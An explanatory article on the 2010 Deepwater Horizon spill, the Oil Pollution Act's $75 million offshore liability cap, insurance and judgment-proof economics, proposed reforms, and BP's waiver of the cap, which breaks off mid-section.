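# Deepwater Horizon and the limits of statutory liability caps

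## What happened in the Gulf in 2010, and what did the law limit?

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the largest in US waters, began on 20 April 2010, when a well that the oil company BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The spill tested a liability cap, which is a legal limit on what a company must pay for one accident. For offshore wells, a federal statute, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, capped damages at $75 million, where damages means certain listed losses such as lost profits and harmed wildlife. BP and the other companies responsible for the spill nevertheless paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

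Those two figures measure different things. The cap applied to only one part of what a spiller owes, and only if the company and its contractors met certain conditions. Anyone drawing lessons from the spill for another industry, such as nuclear power or the training of the most capable AI models, needs to know which part and which conditions.

### The accident and the companies

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig, had almost completed BP's Macondo well off the coast of Louisiana when a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from the well, caused an explosion and fire. Eleven crew members died. The rig sank two days later, and oil escaped from the well over about 84 days.

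The amount of oil released is uncertain. Ramseur (2011), in *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, put it at more than 200 million gallons, 17% of which BP recovered before it could enter the Gulf. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service, for which Ramseur wrote, put the release at more than 100 million gallons. The difference matters financially because the federal government charges one of its civil fines for a spill by the barrel.

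BP had a 65% share in the well, Anadarko Petroleum had 25% and MOEX Offshore had 10%. BP ran the project from a rig owned by Transocean and had hired Halliburton to pump in the cement that holds the well's steel pipe in place and keeps oil and gas from rising around it. Dividing the work this way is ordinary practice offshore, but it allows each company to blame the others after an accident. The Oil Pollution Act contains several rules that keep people who have lost money out of that dispute.

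### From the Exxon Valdez to the Oil Pollution Act

Congress wrote the Act in response to a much smaller spill in 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez released about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The clean-up cost about $2 billion, and the harm to natural resources came to another $1 billion, both in 1990 dollars. Federal rules on oil spills were then spread across four statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010) explained that under the main one, the Clean Water Act, only the federal government could make a spiller repay clean-up costs. Congress had created a federal fund for oil spills in 1986 but had given it neither money nor permission to spend any. Private claimants could wait a very long time. The dispute over Exxon's punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, lasted until a Supreme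 Court ruling in 2008 and left claimants with roughly a tenth of the $5 billion first awarded in 1994, before interest.

President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. It combined the older rules into one scheme, with much higher liability limits than those of the Clean Water Act. It also added to the losses a spiller must pay for and allowed anyone who had paid for clean-up work under the official response plan to seek reimbursement.

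The scheme makes a "responsible party" answer for a spill, whoever caused it. Under the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, the responsible party for an offshore facility such as a well is the holder of the lease or permit for that area. For a vessel, it is the owner, the operator or a "demise" charterer, who hires a ship without its crew and runs it as their own. BP, Anadarko and MOEX therefore answered for the well, and Transocean answered for the rig to the extent that the rig counted as a vessel. Halliburton was not a responsible party, although others could still try to recover money from it under other law. Lawyers call this arrangement "channelling". Ramseur described its merit as giving victims someone to claim from without agencies and courts first having to work out who caused the spill.

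Liability under the Act is strict, so a claimant does not have to show that the company was careless. Congress gave "liable" the same meaning as in the oil-spill section of the Clean Water Act, which courts had already read as imposing strict liability. Liability is also joint and several, so a claimant may demand full payment for a loss from any one of the responsible parties, who can then divide the cost among themselves. Anadarko's 25% share in the well therefore did not limit its liability to 25% of each claim.

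A responsible party has very few ways out. Under the U.S. Code it must prove that one of three things, or some combination of them, was the sole cause of the spill:

- an act of God, in the narrow sense of a grave and unforeseen natural event whose effects no amount of care could have prevented;
- an act of war;
- an act or omission of an outsider, provided that the company itself took due care and guarded against what such an outsider might foreseeably do.

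The last of these defences is narrow. Employees and agents do not count as outsiders, and neither does anyone whose act or omission occurs in connection with a contract with the responsible party. BP had contracts with both Transocean and Halliburton, so it could not escape liability by blaming either. Even a company that can blame an outsider must first pay the claimants and then pursue the outsider for the money. A company loses all of these defences if it fails to report the spill, to cooperate with the clean-up or to obey a federal clean-up order.

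### What a spiller owes

A responsible party owes removal costs and damages. Removal costs are the costs of containing and cleaning up oil, and of preventing or reducing pollution when a spill threatens. Governments can recover them, and so can private parties whose work fits the National Contingency Plan, the federal rulebook for responding to spills. Damages cover only the six categories listed in the U.S. Code.

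| Kind of damages | What it covers | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | Injury to, or loss of, land, water, fish, wildlife and similar resources, plus the reasonable cost of assessing the harm | Federal, state, tribal or foreign trustees |
| Property | Injury to real or personal property, and economic loss from its destruction | Whoever owns or leases the property |
| Subsistence use | Loss of natural resources that people rely on to live | Anyone who used the resource in that way, whoever owns it |
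| Government revenues | Net loss of taxes, royalties, rents, fees or profit shares | The federal government, states and local governments |
| Profits and earning capacity | Lost profits or reduced earning power that result from harm to property or natural resources | Any claimant |
| Public services | Net cost of extra services, such as fire protection, during or after the clean-up | States and local governments |

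Under the entry for profits and earning capacity, a claimant need not own what the oil harmed. A hotel that loses guests because oil has washed up on a public beach can claim, and so can a fisherman whose fishing grounds are fouled, provided each can trace the loss to the harm. A spill along a populated coast with fisheries and tourism can lead to a great many claims under this entry alone.

The list does not include injury, illness or death, so the families of the eleven men who died had to seek compensation under other laws. Courts that have considered punitive damages under the Act have also refused to award them.

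### What the cap limits

For an offshore facility the U.S. Code sets the maximum at "the total of all removal costs plus $75,000,000". In symbols, if R stands for removal costs and D for damages, a company that keeps the benefit of the cap owes

R + min(D, $75 million).

The first term has no ceiling, so the company is liable for the full cost of containing and cleaning up the oil. The second term, which covers the six kinds of damages, stops growing once those damages total $75 million.

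The Exxon Valdez spill led to $2 billion of removal costs and $1 billion of damages. If an offshore well had caused the same losses with the cap in force, the company would owe all of the removal costs but only $75 million of the damages. Its share would be $2.075 billion, more than two thirds of the total, and the cap would spare it $925 million. A tanker owner would owe far less, because for ships Congress set a single limit on removal costs and damages together, based on the size of the ship. Ramseur estimates that in 2011 the limit for a single-hull tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez would have been $304 million, about a tenth of the total.

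Inflation had also reduced the real value of the $75 million cap. The Act required the President to adjust the limits for inflation at least every three years, but successive administrations left the offshore cap where Congress had set it in 1990. With those adjustments, it would have been about $125 million by the time Ramseur wrote. Regulators first raised it after the spill.

The Act has a special rule for "mobile offshore drilling units", rigs like the Deepwater Horizon that float and move like ships but drill like fixed platforms. For oil on or above the surface of the water, such a rig counts first as a tanker, with a cap that depends on its tonnage. If the costs exceed that cap, the rig counts as an offshore facility for the excess, and the $75 million cap falls by whatever the responsible party already owes under the tanker rule. The Macondo oil came mostly from the seabed, so most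 of the liability fell to the leaseholders and came under the offshore cap.

A company that is liable for a spill may not have the money to pay, so Congress requires offshore operators to show financial responsibility, which is proof, through insurance or other means, that they can pay a set amount if they cause a spill. In 2010 the amount for federal waters started at $35 million and rose with the size of the worst spill a facility might cause, up to $150 million for anything above 105,000 barrels. At 42 gallons to the barrel, Ramseur's estimate of the Macondo spill comes to about 4.8 million barrels, some 45 times the threshold for the $150 million requirement.

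### How a company loses the cap

A company can lose the protection of the cap because of what caused the spill or what the company does afterwards.

On the side of causes, a company loses the cap if gross negligence or wilful misconduct proximately caused the spill. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, well beyond an ordinary lapse; a proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone to account for it. The company also loses the cap if a violation of an applicable federal safety, construction or operating regulation proximately caused the spill. After the spill, it loses the cap by failing or refusing to do any of the following:

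- report the spill as the law requires, if it knows or has reason to know of it;
- give all reasonable cooperation and assistance that the responsible official asks for in the clean-up;
- obey a federal order about the clean-up, unless it has sufficient cause not to.

A regulatory violation is much easier to establish than gross negligence, which requires a judgement about how careless people were that lawyers can dispute for years. Proving a violation means showing that somebody broke a rule and that the breach led to the spill, and only the second point leaves comparable room for argument. Detailed federal rules govern offshore drilling, so investigators have many possible violations to check after a blowout. A company can therefore lose the cap without having been grossly careless, and arguably without having been careless at all.

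A responsible party can also lose its cap through someone else's fault. The June 2010 summary by the Congressional Research Service mentioned only misconduct or violations by a responsible party, but the statute also covers the party's agents, employees and anyone acting under a contract with it, except for certain carriage by rail. If the crew or engineers of BP's contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, had caused the blowout by breaking a federal drilling rule, BP would have lost the cap.

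A company that loses the cap owes all six kinds of damages in full, because the limit disappears entirely rather than rising in proportion to fault. Regardless of the limits, the owner or operator of a well on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control where Macondo lies, must pay all the removal costs of federal, state and local governments, even if it has one of the complete defences. An operator whose well was destroyed by a freak natural event might therefore owe nothing to fishermen but still have to pay the Coast Guard's removal costs.

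This makes the cap hard to rely on during a spill. Nobody can know in the first weeks whether a contractor broke a rule or whether the breach caused the blowout. The Coast Guard office that handles these cases has written, as quoted by Ramseur, that liability limits are "not usually well defined until long after response", and it may take litigation to settle them. Meanwhile, people with losses normally present their claims to the responsible party first. If the company denies all liability, or has not settled a claim within 90 days, the claimant may sue or turn to a federal fund. The company therefore has to decide whether to stop paying at $75 million long before it can be sure that the cap will apply, and it faces open-ended liability if it guesses wrong. BP waived the cap later in 2010, before any court had ruled on whether it applied.

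### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

The federal fund is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (the Fund), which the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center manages. It gives federal agencies money to start work on a spill at once, before the responsible party has paid or even been identified. It also pays claims that a responsible party has refused or left unsettled. Where a cap applies, the Fund covers losses above it, and a responsible party that has paid more than its limit can ask the Fund for the difference. The government can then try to recover whatever the responsible party still owes.

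The money historically came from the oil industry as a whole, through a tax on each barrel of domestic and imported oil. Congress set the tax at 5 cents a barrel from 1990, let it lapse at the end of 1994, revived it in 2006 and later raised it in steps to 9 cents. It lapsed for a year in 2019. The IRS, the US tax authority, confirmed that it expired again on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. The rest of the money comes from interest, fines and sums recovered from spillers. The fines include civil penalties for the Deepwater Horizon spill, from which the Fund is due to receive $76 million a year until 2031 under a settlement. The Fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to about $1.7 billion in 2010 and $9.6 billion in 2024.

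To stop a single spill from emptying the Fund, the law limits how much it can pay per incident, however large its balance. In 2010 the limit was $1 billion, of which at most $500 million could go toward assessing and compensating harm to natural resources. Congress raised these limits in December 2022, and the U.S. Code now sets them at $1.5 billion and $750 million. In the example of the imaginary well with the Exxon Valdez's bill, the liability cap spared the company $925 million, all of it for harm to natural resources. Under the 2010 rules the Fund could have paid at most $500 million of that, leaving $425 million without a payer under the federal scheme. Today the gap would be $175 million.

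The $1 billion ceiling also applies to the Fund's total spending, without subtracting repayments. By November 2010 the Fund had spent or committed more than $690 million on the Deepwater Horizon. BP had repaid over $600 million by January 2011, but according to Ramseur those repayments did not free any room under the ceiling. The Fund stayed within its limit because BP paid most of the costs directly rather than through the Fund.

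The Act provides no federal money for these claims beyond the Fund itself, and the Fund's power to borrow from the Treasury ended in 1994. If the money in the Fund or the amount left under the ceiling cannot cover every claim, the Fund pays claims in full in the order they became final until it reaches either limit, and later claimants wait.

### What the cap never covered

The $75 million limit applies to liability for damages under the Oil Pollution Act, and a spill on this scale gives rise to several other kinds of bill. The U.S. Code expressly leaves federal, state and local governments free to impose further liability and to set civil and criminal penalties. The main items outside the cap on an offshore well are:

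- removal costs;
- the Clean Water Act penalty, a civil fine for each barrel spilled, and other civil fines;
- criminal fines;
- liability under state law, including judge-made common law;
- claims for injury, illness or death, which fall outside the Act's six kinds of damages.

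## Why would a legislature cap the liability of a dangerous industry?

The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2010 that the $75 million limit came in a package with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Such limits predated the Oil Pollution Act. According to Jones (2010), in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*, Congress had capped removal costs at $50 million per facility in 1977, and members added limits to the 1990 bill when the Senate and the House reconciled their versions. Jones suspects the influence of oil lobbyists but does not document it.

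The blowout forced supporters of the cap to defend it in public. On 4 May 2010 Senator Robert Menendez and six colleagues introduced a bill to raise the limit to $10 billion. They backdated its effective date to five days before the accident so that it would apply to BP. Insurers, maritime lawyers and politicians from oil states soon told Congress what they thought a much higher limit would do.

### The case for a cap

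Insurers want to know the most they could lose before they sell a policy. Robert Hartwig, an economist who headed the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told a House committee that $10 billion in liability was more than insurers could handle. He warned that raising the cap that far could drive drillers out of US waters, PropertyCasualty360 reported in *Liability cap hike could drive drillers out of U.S. waters, institute warns* (2010). Vincent Foley, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, said that companies must show financial responsibility and that most might be unable to do so if the limits were higher. The firm published his testimony as *Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability* (2010).

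The burden would fall hardest on smaller companies. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska blocked quick passage of the Menendez bill because she feared it would put them out of business. The trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor, in *Oil Spill Liability Solution*, credited independents (producers other than the oil majors) with the fast development of the deepwater Gulf. Companies had developed nearly half of the reserves there, compared with a quarter in Brazil and Angola. That comparison is weak evidence because those waters differ in many ways besides the size of the companies drilling there. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey disagreed with Murkowski, saying "so be it" if an independent did that kind of damage and lost its business as a result.

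Victims may also gain from a cap if they get something in return. Under ordinary negligence law, they must prove that the company was careless, and even then it may be unable to pay. A legislature can offer the industry a limit in exchange for strict liability and guaranteed insurance. Victims are then better off in any accident that does less damage than the limit.

The bargain is much worse for victims of a large accident. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets causes $10 billion of damage. Under a $75 million cap with strict liability and guaranteed insurance, victims are certain to share $75 million. If there is no cap but they must prove carelessness, they share $1 billion if they win. On average, the capped scheme pays them more only if their chance of winning is below 7.5%. Long delays, legal fees and a public fund that pays above the cap would each raise that threshold somewhat.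 A statement printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-679, Part 3* said the Fund's purpose was to spread such excess losses across the oil industry, but criticized the ceiling on what it could pay.

An industry may ask for a liability cap in return for its consent to strict liability and compulsory insurance. The bargain is a political one, because both measures work without a cap, and several of the reforms that scholars proposed after 2010 kept them and dropped the cap.

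### What makes a loss insurable

An insurer collects premiums now and promises to pay for losses later. It can reliably keep that promise if it can estimate the odds and cost of a loss, the losses it covers are largely independent of one another, and no single loss is too big for its premiums and capital to absorb.

Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 1% chance in any year of causing a $10,000 loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and in a typical year the bill will be within about 1% of that. Now suppose it covers 100 wells instead, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $10 billion accident. It expects one accident a year, at a cost of $10 billion. Even if the accidents are independent, about 37% of years will bring none and about 26% will bring two or more, costing at least $20 billion. An insurer that charged only the expected cost would need a further $10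 billion or more in reserve to survive such years, and investors want a return on that reserve. The insurer therefore has to charge well above the expected loss or limit its cover.

Estimating the odds is harder still. In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not, and ignorance, where they cannot list what might happen. People have few chances to learn from rare disasters. Losses from these disasters also tend to have "fat tails", so the largest loss on record may be three or even ten times the second largest, and past experience is a poor guide to the worst case.

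At the Macondo well, for example, the risk model used by both industry and government predicted that a large spill would most likely release 4,600 barrels, according to *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen et al., 2011), a study from the research institute Resources for the Future. The model also predicted that six leases including Macondo would together spill no more than 26,000 barrels over forty years of production. The well released nearly five million. An insurer that had priced its cover from the model's most likely figure would have been wrong by a factor of about 1,000 on the size of the spill alone.

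Independence is less of a problem for oil than for hurricanes, since one well rarely blows out because another has. It can still fail. A single blowout may bring claims against the operator, the rig owner and the cement contractor at once, possibly under policies from the same insurers, and a hidden fault in a widely used safety device would link wells that seem unrelated.

A liability cap helps an insurer estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. Insurers can also know their maximum loss without a cap, because a policy can set its own limit. An insurer can sell $500 million of cover to a company with unlimited liability and know that it will never pay more than $500 million. The industry's argument is strongest where the law makes a company insure its whole liability as a condition of operating, which was Foley's concern. Congress could have raised the cap to $10 billion and left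 the insurance requirement at $150 million, although smaller companies would then have drilled with a large uninsured exposure. The offshore cap also never set a firm maximum, because it had exceptions and did not limit removal costs.

It is an empirical question whether private markets would supply far more cover if the law required it. James Boyd, an economist at Resources for the Future, wrote in 2001 that they had done so at reasonable cost "in every regulatory context to date". *Preventing Industrial Disasters in a Time of Climate Change* (Arnold, 2018) cites this finding in support of wider insurance mandates. But the offshore mandate never exceeded $150 million, so it offers little evidence of whether insurers would cover $10 billion. It is also hard to tell why insurers withdraw from a market. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, published by the Cato Institute, considers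 whether an earlier collapse in the market for pollution cover showed that such losses are uninsurable, that the market had a fixable flaw, or only that it had reached a low point in its cycle.

### What a cap does to safety

The main objection to a cap is that a company has no financial reason to prevent harm it will not pay for. Jones quotes the economist Michael Greenstone on the executives who choose where to drill: "With the cap, they can largely ignore the potential damage beyond cleanup costs." They will therefore drill some wells that are not worth the risk, including wells close to shore, where a spill would do the most harm.

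The cap is also a subsidy, because people on the coast, or taxpayers, bear part of the expected cost of each well, and they bear more when the well is more dangerous. Supporters of offshore drilling might answer that domestic oil benefits the country in ways drillers cannot charge for, such as national security. Viscusi and Zeckhauser reply that any such benefit comes from all domestic oil, so the government should subsidise all of it equally rather than favour the riskiest wells.

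Jones goes further and argues that the cap helped to cause the Deepwater Horizon disaster, since BP's managers must have weighed it when they decided what risks to take. This is an inference from motive, because Jones cites congressional investigators who found that BP had repeatedly chosen the cheaper or faster option, but cites no document in which anyone at BP mentions the cap. Even with the cap, the companies would have borne the removal costs and the loss of the rig and the oil. Craig Thomas, an economist whom Jones interviewed, argued that the limit managers expect to apply is the one that affects safety, so a cap that later fails to hold can encourage risk-taking beforehand and still leave the company with the full bill.

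### The judgment-proof problem

Abolishing the cap alone would not restore the missing incentive, because a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for anyone who cannot pay a judgment in full, and shows how this affects behaviour before an accident. A person with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss treats it like a $30,000 loss, because either would take everything they have.

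The model behind this is short. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h.

The best level of care is the one at which another dollar spent reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A strictly liable company with assets y will instead try to minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, y).

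If y is smaller than h, each dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on care. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none. A legal cap c has the same effect as a shortage of assets, because the company pays only the smallest of h, y and c after an accident. Once the cap exceeds a company's assets, raising it further doesn't change how much care that company takes.

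Low assets also distort the decision whether to enter a business. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because the utility can lose at most $100 million. Such a company will also be reluctant to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Cohen and colleagues note that drillers also have a reason to stay small.

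Shavell also found that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so taking care eliminates all of its expected liability. Under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. A legislature that imposes strict liability in exchange for a cap makes it easier for victims to claim, but may weaken the incentive for companies with few assets to take care.

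### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution saves society more than it costs. Suppose also that the company is strictly liable, that all the harm counts as damages subject to the cap, and that the company considers only what it expects to pay.

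| Company's position | Most it would pay | Yearly saving from the precaution | Takes it for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million cap | $75 million | $375,000 | No |
| No cap, $1 billion in assets | $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| No cap, $4 billion in assets | $4 billion | $20 million | Indifferent |
| No cap, $10 billion or more in assets | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |

The saving is half of one per cent of the most the company would pay, so the $20 million precaution is worth buying only if that maximum exceeds $20 million ÷ 0.005, or $4 billion. Both the legal limit and the company's means must be above that figure. Raising the cap tenfold, to $750 million, would therefore not change the company's decision, and neither would abolishing the cap if the company had only $1 billion.

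Abolishing the cap would still affect cheaper measures. If the same reduction in risk cost $3 million a year, a company with $1 billion in assets would refuse to pay for it under the cap but would pay without the cap, because it would save $5 million. The negligence rule also lowers the level of assets at which a company would take the $20 million precaution. If a court would treat that precaution as proper care, taking it removes the company's liability altogether, so the company gains once 1% of its assets exceeds $20 million, which happens at $2 billion rather than $4 billion.

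Compulsory insurance can change the result without making the company richer. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The company therefore spends $20 million on the precaution to save $50 million in premiums. The premium also corrects the decision to drill. A well that earns $60 million a year before accident costs would not cover the combined $70 million cost of insurance and the precaution, so nobody would drill it. Under the $75 million cap, the company would expect to pay only $750,000 a year in damages and would drill the well.

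All of this depends on whether the insurer can tell if the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the company saves nothing. Because the policy covers the whole loss, the company's own $1 billion is no longer at stake either, so it has no financial reason to take even the $3 million measure. Shavell proved that under these conditions a duty to insure in full leads companies to take no care. He expected insurers to be good at checking safety equipment, which an inspector can see, but bad at checking conduct, such as how thoroughly a utility trains its operators. Insurers would find it hard to price many of the errors behind the Macondo blowout, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser say were judgements people made under stress in unfamiliar conditions.

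Mandates also shut some companies out. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares a duty to insure with a rule that bars anyone without a certain level of assets from an activity. A person with $100,000 gains $100 from cutting the chance of a large accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of insurance and an insurer that can observe care, the gain is $500. The asset rule doesn't improve the incentives of those it admits, and it excludes some people who would have produced more benefit than harm. It may still be the better choice where insurers cannot observe care, because compulsory insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful. In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always below the full harm, and the best insurance requirement may be too.

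### Designs proposed after 2010

The simplest proposals replaced the cap with an insurance requirement. While oil was still escaping, the Bush School of Texas A&M University published a policy brief that proposed requiring operators to carry cover for their full liability. The Heritage Foundation's *Oil Spill Liability* proposed that private assessors set the amount of cover for each operation and that federal regulators certify that the company had it, through insurance, a pool, dedicated assets or its own balance sheet. Requiring full cover raises the problem of insurance capacity that Hartwig warned about. Letting assessors set the amount avoids this problem only if they can judge the worst case, and the experts who modelled Macondo expected at most 26,000 barrels.

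#### Two-tier liability

Viscusi and Zeckhauser accepted that no company could cover every conceivable spill. They also warned that merely abolishing the cap might drive out careful companies with a lot to lose, while small ones would carry on, knowing that bankruptcy limited their losses. Under their scheme, only the leaseholder that drills the well is liable to victims. Its liability is strict and uncapped, but excludes punitive damages and indirect losses. The leaseholder may recover money from its contractors under whatever terms they have agreed.

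In the first tier, the leaseholder must prove that it can pay a large sum from assets, insurance and contributions from partners. For the deepwater Gulf they suggested $20 billion, the size of the fund that BP set up for claims. In the second, it pays a yearly tax equal to the expected harm above that sum. If a well has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing more than $20 billion of harm, and such a spill would cost $50 billion on average, the tax is

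1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million a year.

The first tier solves the problem in the worked example. A company with $20 billion in backing faces the whole $10 billion loss, so it pays for the precaution, provided that any insurers monitor it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that few companies could qualify, which would reduce competition, but they see no good reason to let companies risk catastrophic harm that nobody would compensate.

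The tax is less secure because it depends on an estimate of the very small odds of a spill at a particular well. Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves argue that regulators lack the expertise to judge drilling safety. They call their figures illustrative, and they rely mainly on liability after the event because such estimates are difficult. If a safer design halved the odds, the tax ought to fall to $15 million, but regulators would have to recognise the improvement. Otherwise the tax would discourage drilling in general without rewarding care. It would also raise money slowly. A hundred wells each paying $30 million a year would need ten years to raise the $30 billion that one such spill would require above the first tier.

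In *Catastrophic Oil Spills and the Problem of Insurance*, the insurance law scholar Kenneth Abraham (2011) offers three explanations of why cover falls so far short of the losses from a large spill. The cause of purely economic losses, such as a hotel's empty rooms, is difficult to prove. Pollution has long been awkward to insure. And the companies likely to face claims are already diversified across many projects, so they have little need to buy large policies. Abraham criticises both a tax on drillers for liability beyond their assets and insurance, and mandatory insurance far above what companies can or do buy. His explanations suggest why neither would easily close the gap. If large oil companies buy little cover because they can absorb most losses themselves, a mandate makes them pay for protection they do not need. For small companies, the same mandate would depend on insurers taking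 on the pollution losses they have traditionally avoided.

#### Liability equal to the worst case

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company has an incentive to take the right amount of care when its potential liability, including fines and damages, equals the social harm of the worst spill it might cause. Greater liability would lead to wasteful precautions. They judge that the $75 million cap often does not limit what a company owes, because the cap has exceptions and other laws apply, but that it probably still reduces what companies expect to pay. They also consider financial responsibility requirements, government oversight, mandatory insurance and risk-based drilling fees.

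Their own analysis gives two reasons why a high limit might achieve less than hoped. First, courts do not award some of the costs of a spill, such as public health costs or the distress of people who have lost their livelihoods, so even unlimited liability would not cover the full harm. Second, managers, rather than the company itself, decide whether to spend money on safety. Stock options reward managers when a risk pays off but do not penalize them equally when it fails, and shareholders can seldom see enough of what happens on a rig to correct this imbalance.

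#### An industry pool

Another option is to make the whole industry pay for losses that one company cannot cover. Ramseur suggested that Congress might consider an industry-financed fund, like the one for nuclear power, to supplement or replace the existing scheme. This would raise far more money than a single small driller has, but it would also spread the cost of one company's carelessness across the others. In the worked example, suppose the company pays the first $1 billion and shares the remaining $9 billion equally with 29 others. Its own bill is $1.3 billion, so the precaution saves it $6.5 million a year, and it still declines to spend $20 million. The other 29 would each have a reason to press it to take the precaution, but they could do so effectively only if they could see how it ran its wells and had some power over it.

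Ramseur also set out the case for leaving the law unchanged. Catastrophic spills in US waters have been rare, and the existing limits and the Fund may be enough for more common spills. On this view, a scheme that could withstand another Deepwater Horizon might cost more than it was worth. The argument depends on how often such a spill will occur, and one large accident in the twenty years after the Act is very little evidence of that.

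## Did the cap ever protect BP?

In October 2010, while reformers were arguing over what should replace the $75 million cap, BP waived it in a court filing that also denied gross negligence. The court did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014, nearly four years later, so that finding did not break the cap, contrary to a common account of the spill. By then, the main sum at stake was a fine to which the cap had never applied.

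### From a promise to a waiver

Ten days after the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told Reuters that the company took full responsibility and would honour "legitimate claims for damages". On 10 May BP's US general counsel wrote to the attorneys general of the five Gulf states that the cap was "not relevant". The next day Lamar McKay, the head of BP America, told senators that he expected costs to exceed $75 million and called this "irrelevant", Courthouse News reported.

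The word "legitimate" left BP considerable room to contest claims. At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell listed possible losses and asked McKay which ones BP would pay for. He balked at paying for lost tax revenue, damage to the reputation of Louisiana's fisheries and the effects on further drilling, according to emptywheel's blog post *Maria Cantwell Tries to Get BP to Define “Legitimate Claims”* (2010). Yet the Oil Pollution Act lists lost tax revenue as one of its six kinds of damages. Hayward told Senator Bill Nelson that responsibility for economic damages would have to be "worked out in the future", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators briefed on BP role in gulf spill containment*.

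Paying claims above the cap was also different from giving up the cap. BP could have kept every promise it made in May and still asked the Fund to repay whatever it had spent above its limit. Two cabinet secretaries tried to rule this out on 14 May. Salazar and Napolitano (2010) wrote to Hayward that they understood BP would not rely on the cap to refuse compensation or seek repayment from taxpayers or the Fund. They wanted BP to correct them publicly and immediately if they had misunderstood, so silence from BP would look like agreement.

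### The $20 billion fund

BP made a firmer commitment on 16 June, after four hours of talks at the White House. It agreed to put $20 billion, about 267 times the $75 million cap, into an account for claims. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the deal recorded that BP would not use the cap to avoid liability. Obama (2010) called the cap clearly insufficient in *Remarks of President Barack Obama on Meeting with BP*.

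BP (2010) announced that it would pay $3 billion into the account in the third quarter of 2010, $2 billion in the fourth and then $1.25 billion a quarter until the total reached $20 billion at the end of 2013. In the meantime it would set aside American assets worth $20 billion as security. Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, would decide claims from individuals and businesses. BP had to accept his decisions, but claimants could appeal to a panel of three judges, sue BP or turn to the federal Fund. Governments would continue to bring their claims directly to BP. The account could also pay for court judgments, harm to natural resources and the response costs of states and local governments, but not for fines. Any money left would go back to BP.

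The agreement left the size of BP's liability open, since the $20 billion was neither a minimum nor a maximum. It gave claimants less reason to fear that BP would fail before it paid them.

BP could afford the terms. It expected its operations to bring in more than $30 billion in cash that year before the costs of the spill, about six times each year's payment into the fund, and it planned to sell about $10 billion of assets. But its shareholders lost income, because BP cancelled a dividend due on 21 June and declared none for the next two quarters.

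Whether the President could have forced BP to finance the compensation fund is less clear. Texas Public Radio (2010) reported that Steve Roady, a lawyer at the environmental law firm Earthjustice, thought the government had a very strong case. But the law professor Carl Tobias (2010), in *The President's Proposed System for Compensating the BP Spill Victims*, credited Obama with only "a modicum of power" under the statutes on oil spills, offshore leases and disaster relief. Because BP agreed, no court had to decide the question.

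### The October filing

By October, Judge Carl Barbier of the federal district court in New Orleans was presiding over more than 300 lawsuits about the blowout. He held a hearing on 15 October, five months after McKay's testimony and four months after the agreement with the White House. Plaintiffs' lawyer Steve Herman asked BP's lawyer, Don Haycraft, whether "all legitimate claims" meant claims up to $75 million. Haycraft replied that he was not prepared to answer that in that context, according to Courthouse News. Barbier gave BP a week to state its position in writing.

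BP filed its answer the following Monday. In it, BP (2010) said it had "chosen to waive the statutory limitation on liability" and had already paid claims worth many times the limit. It specifically denied gross negligence. It urged Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX to waive their limits too, and reserved the right to recover money from them and others. Van Hende and Wawryk (2014), in *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law*, date BP's agreement to waive to June. But the June undertaking was a political one, given to the White House. In October, BP repeated it to the judge who would hear the claims.

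Only one BP subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, which held the lease, had waived the cap. Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers did not want to rely on the waiver alone, and on 1 November they asked Barbier to rule that the cap protected no BP company, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Barbier hears motions in BP MDL status conference*.

### Why BP gave the cap up

BP explained that it had always promised to pay legitimate claims. That is true, but it does not explain why the company made the promise or why its lawyer hesitated over it in October.

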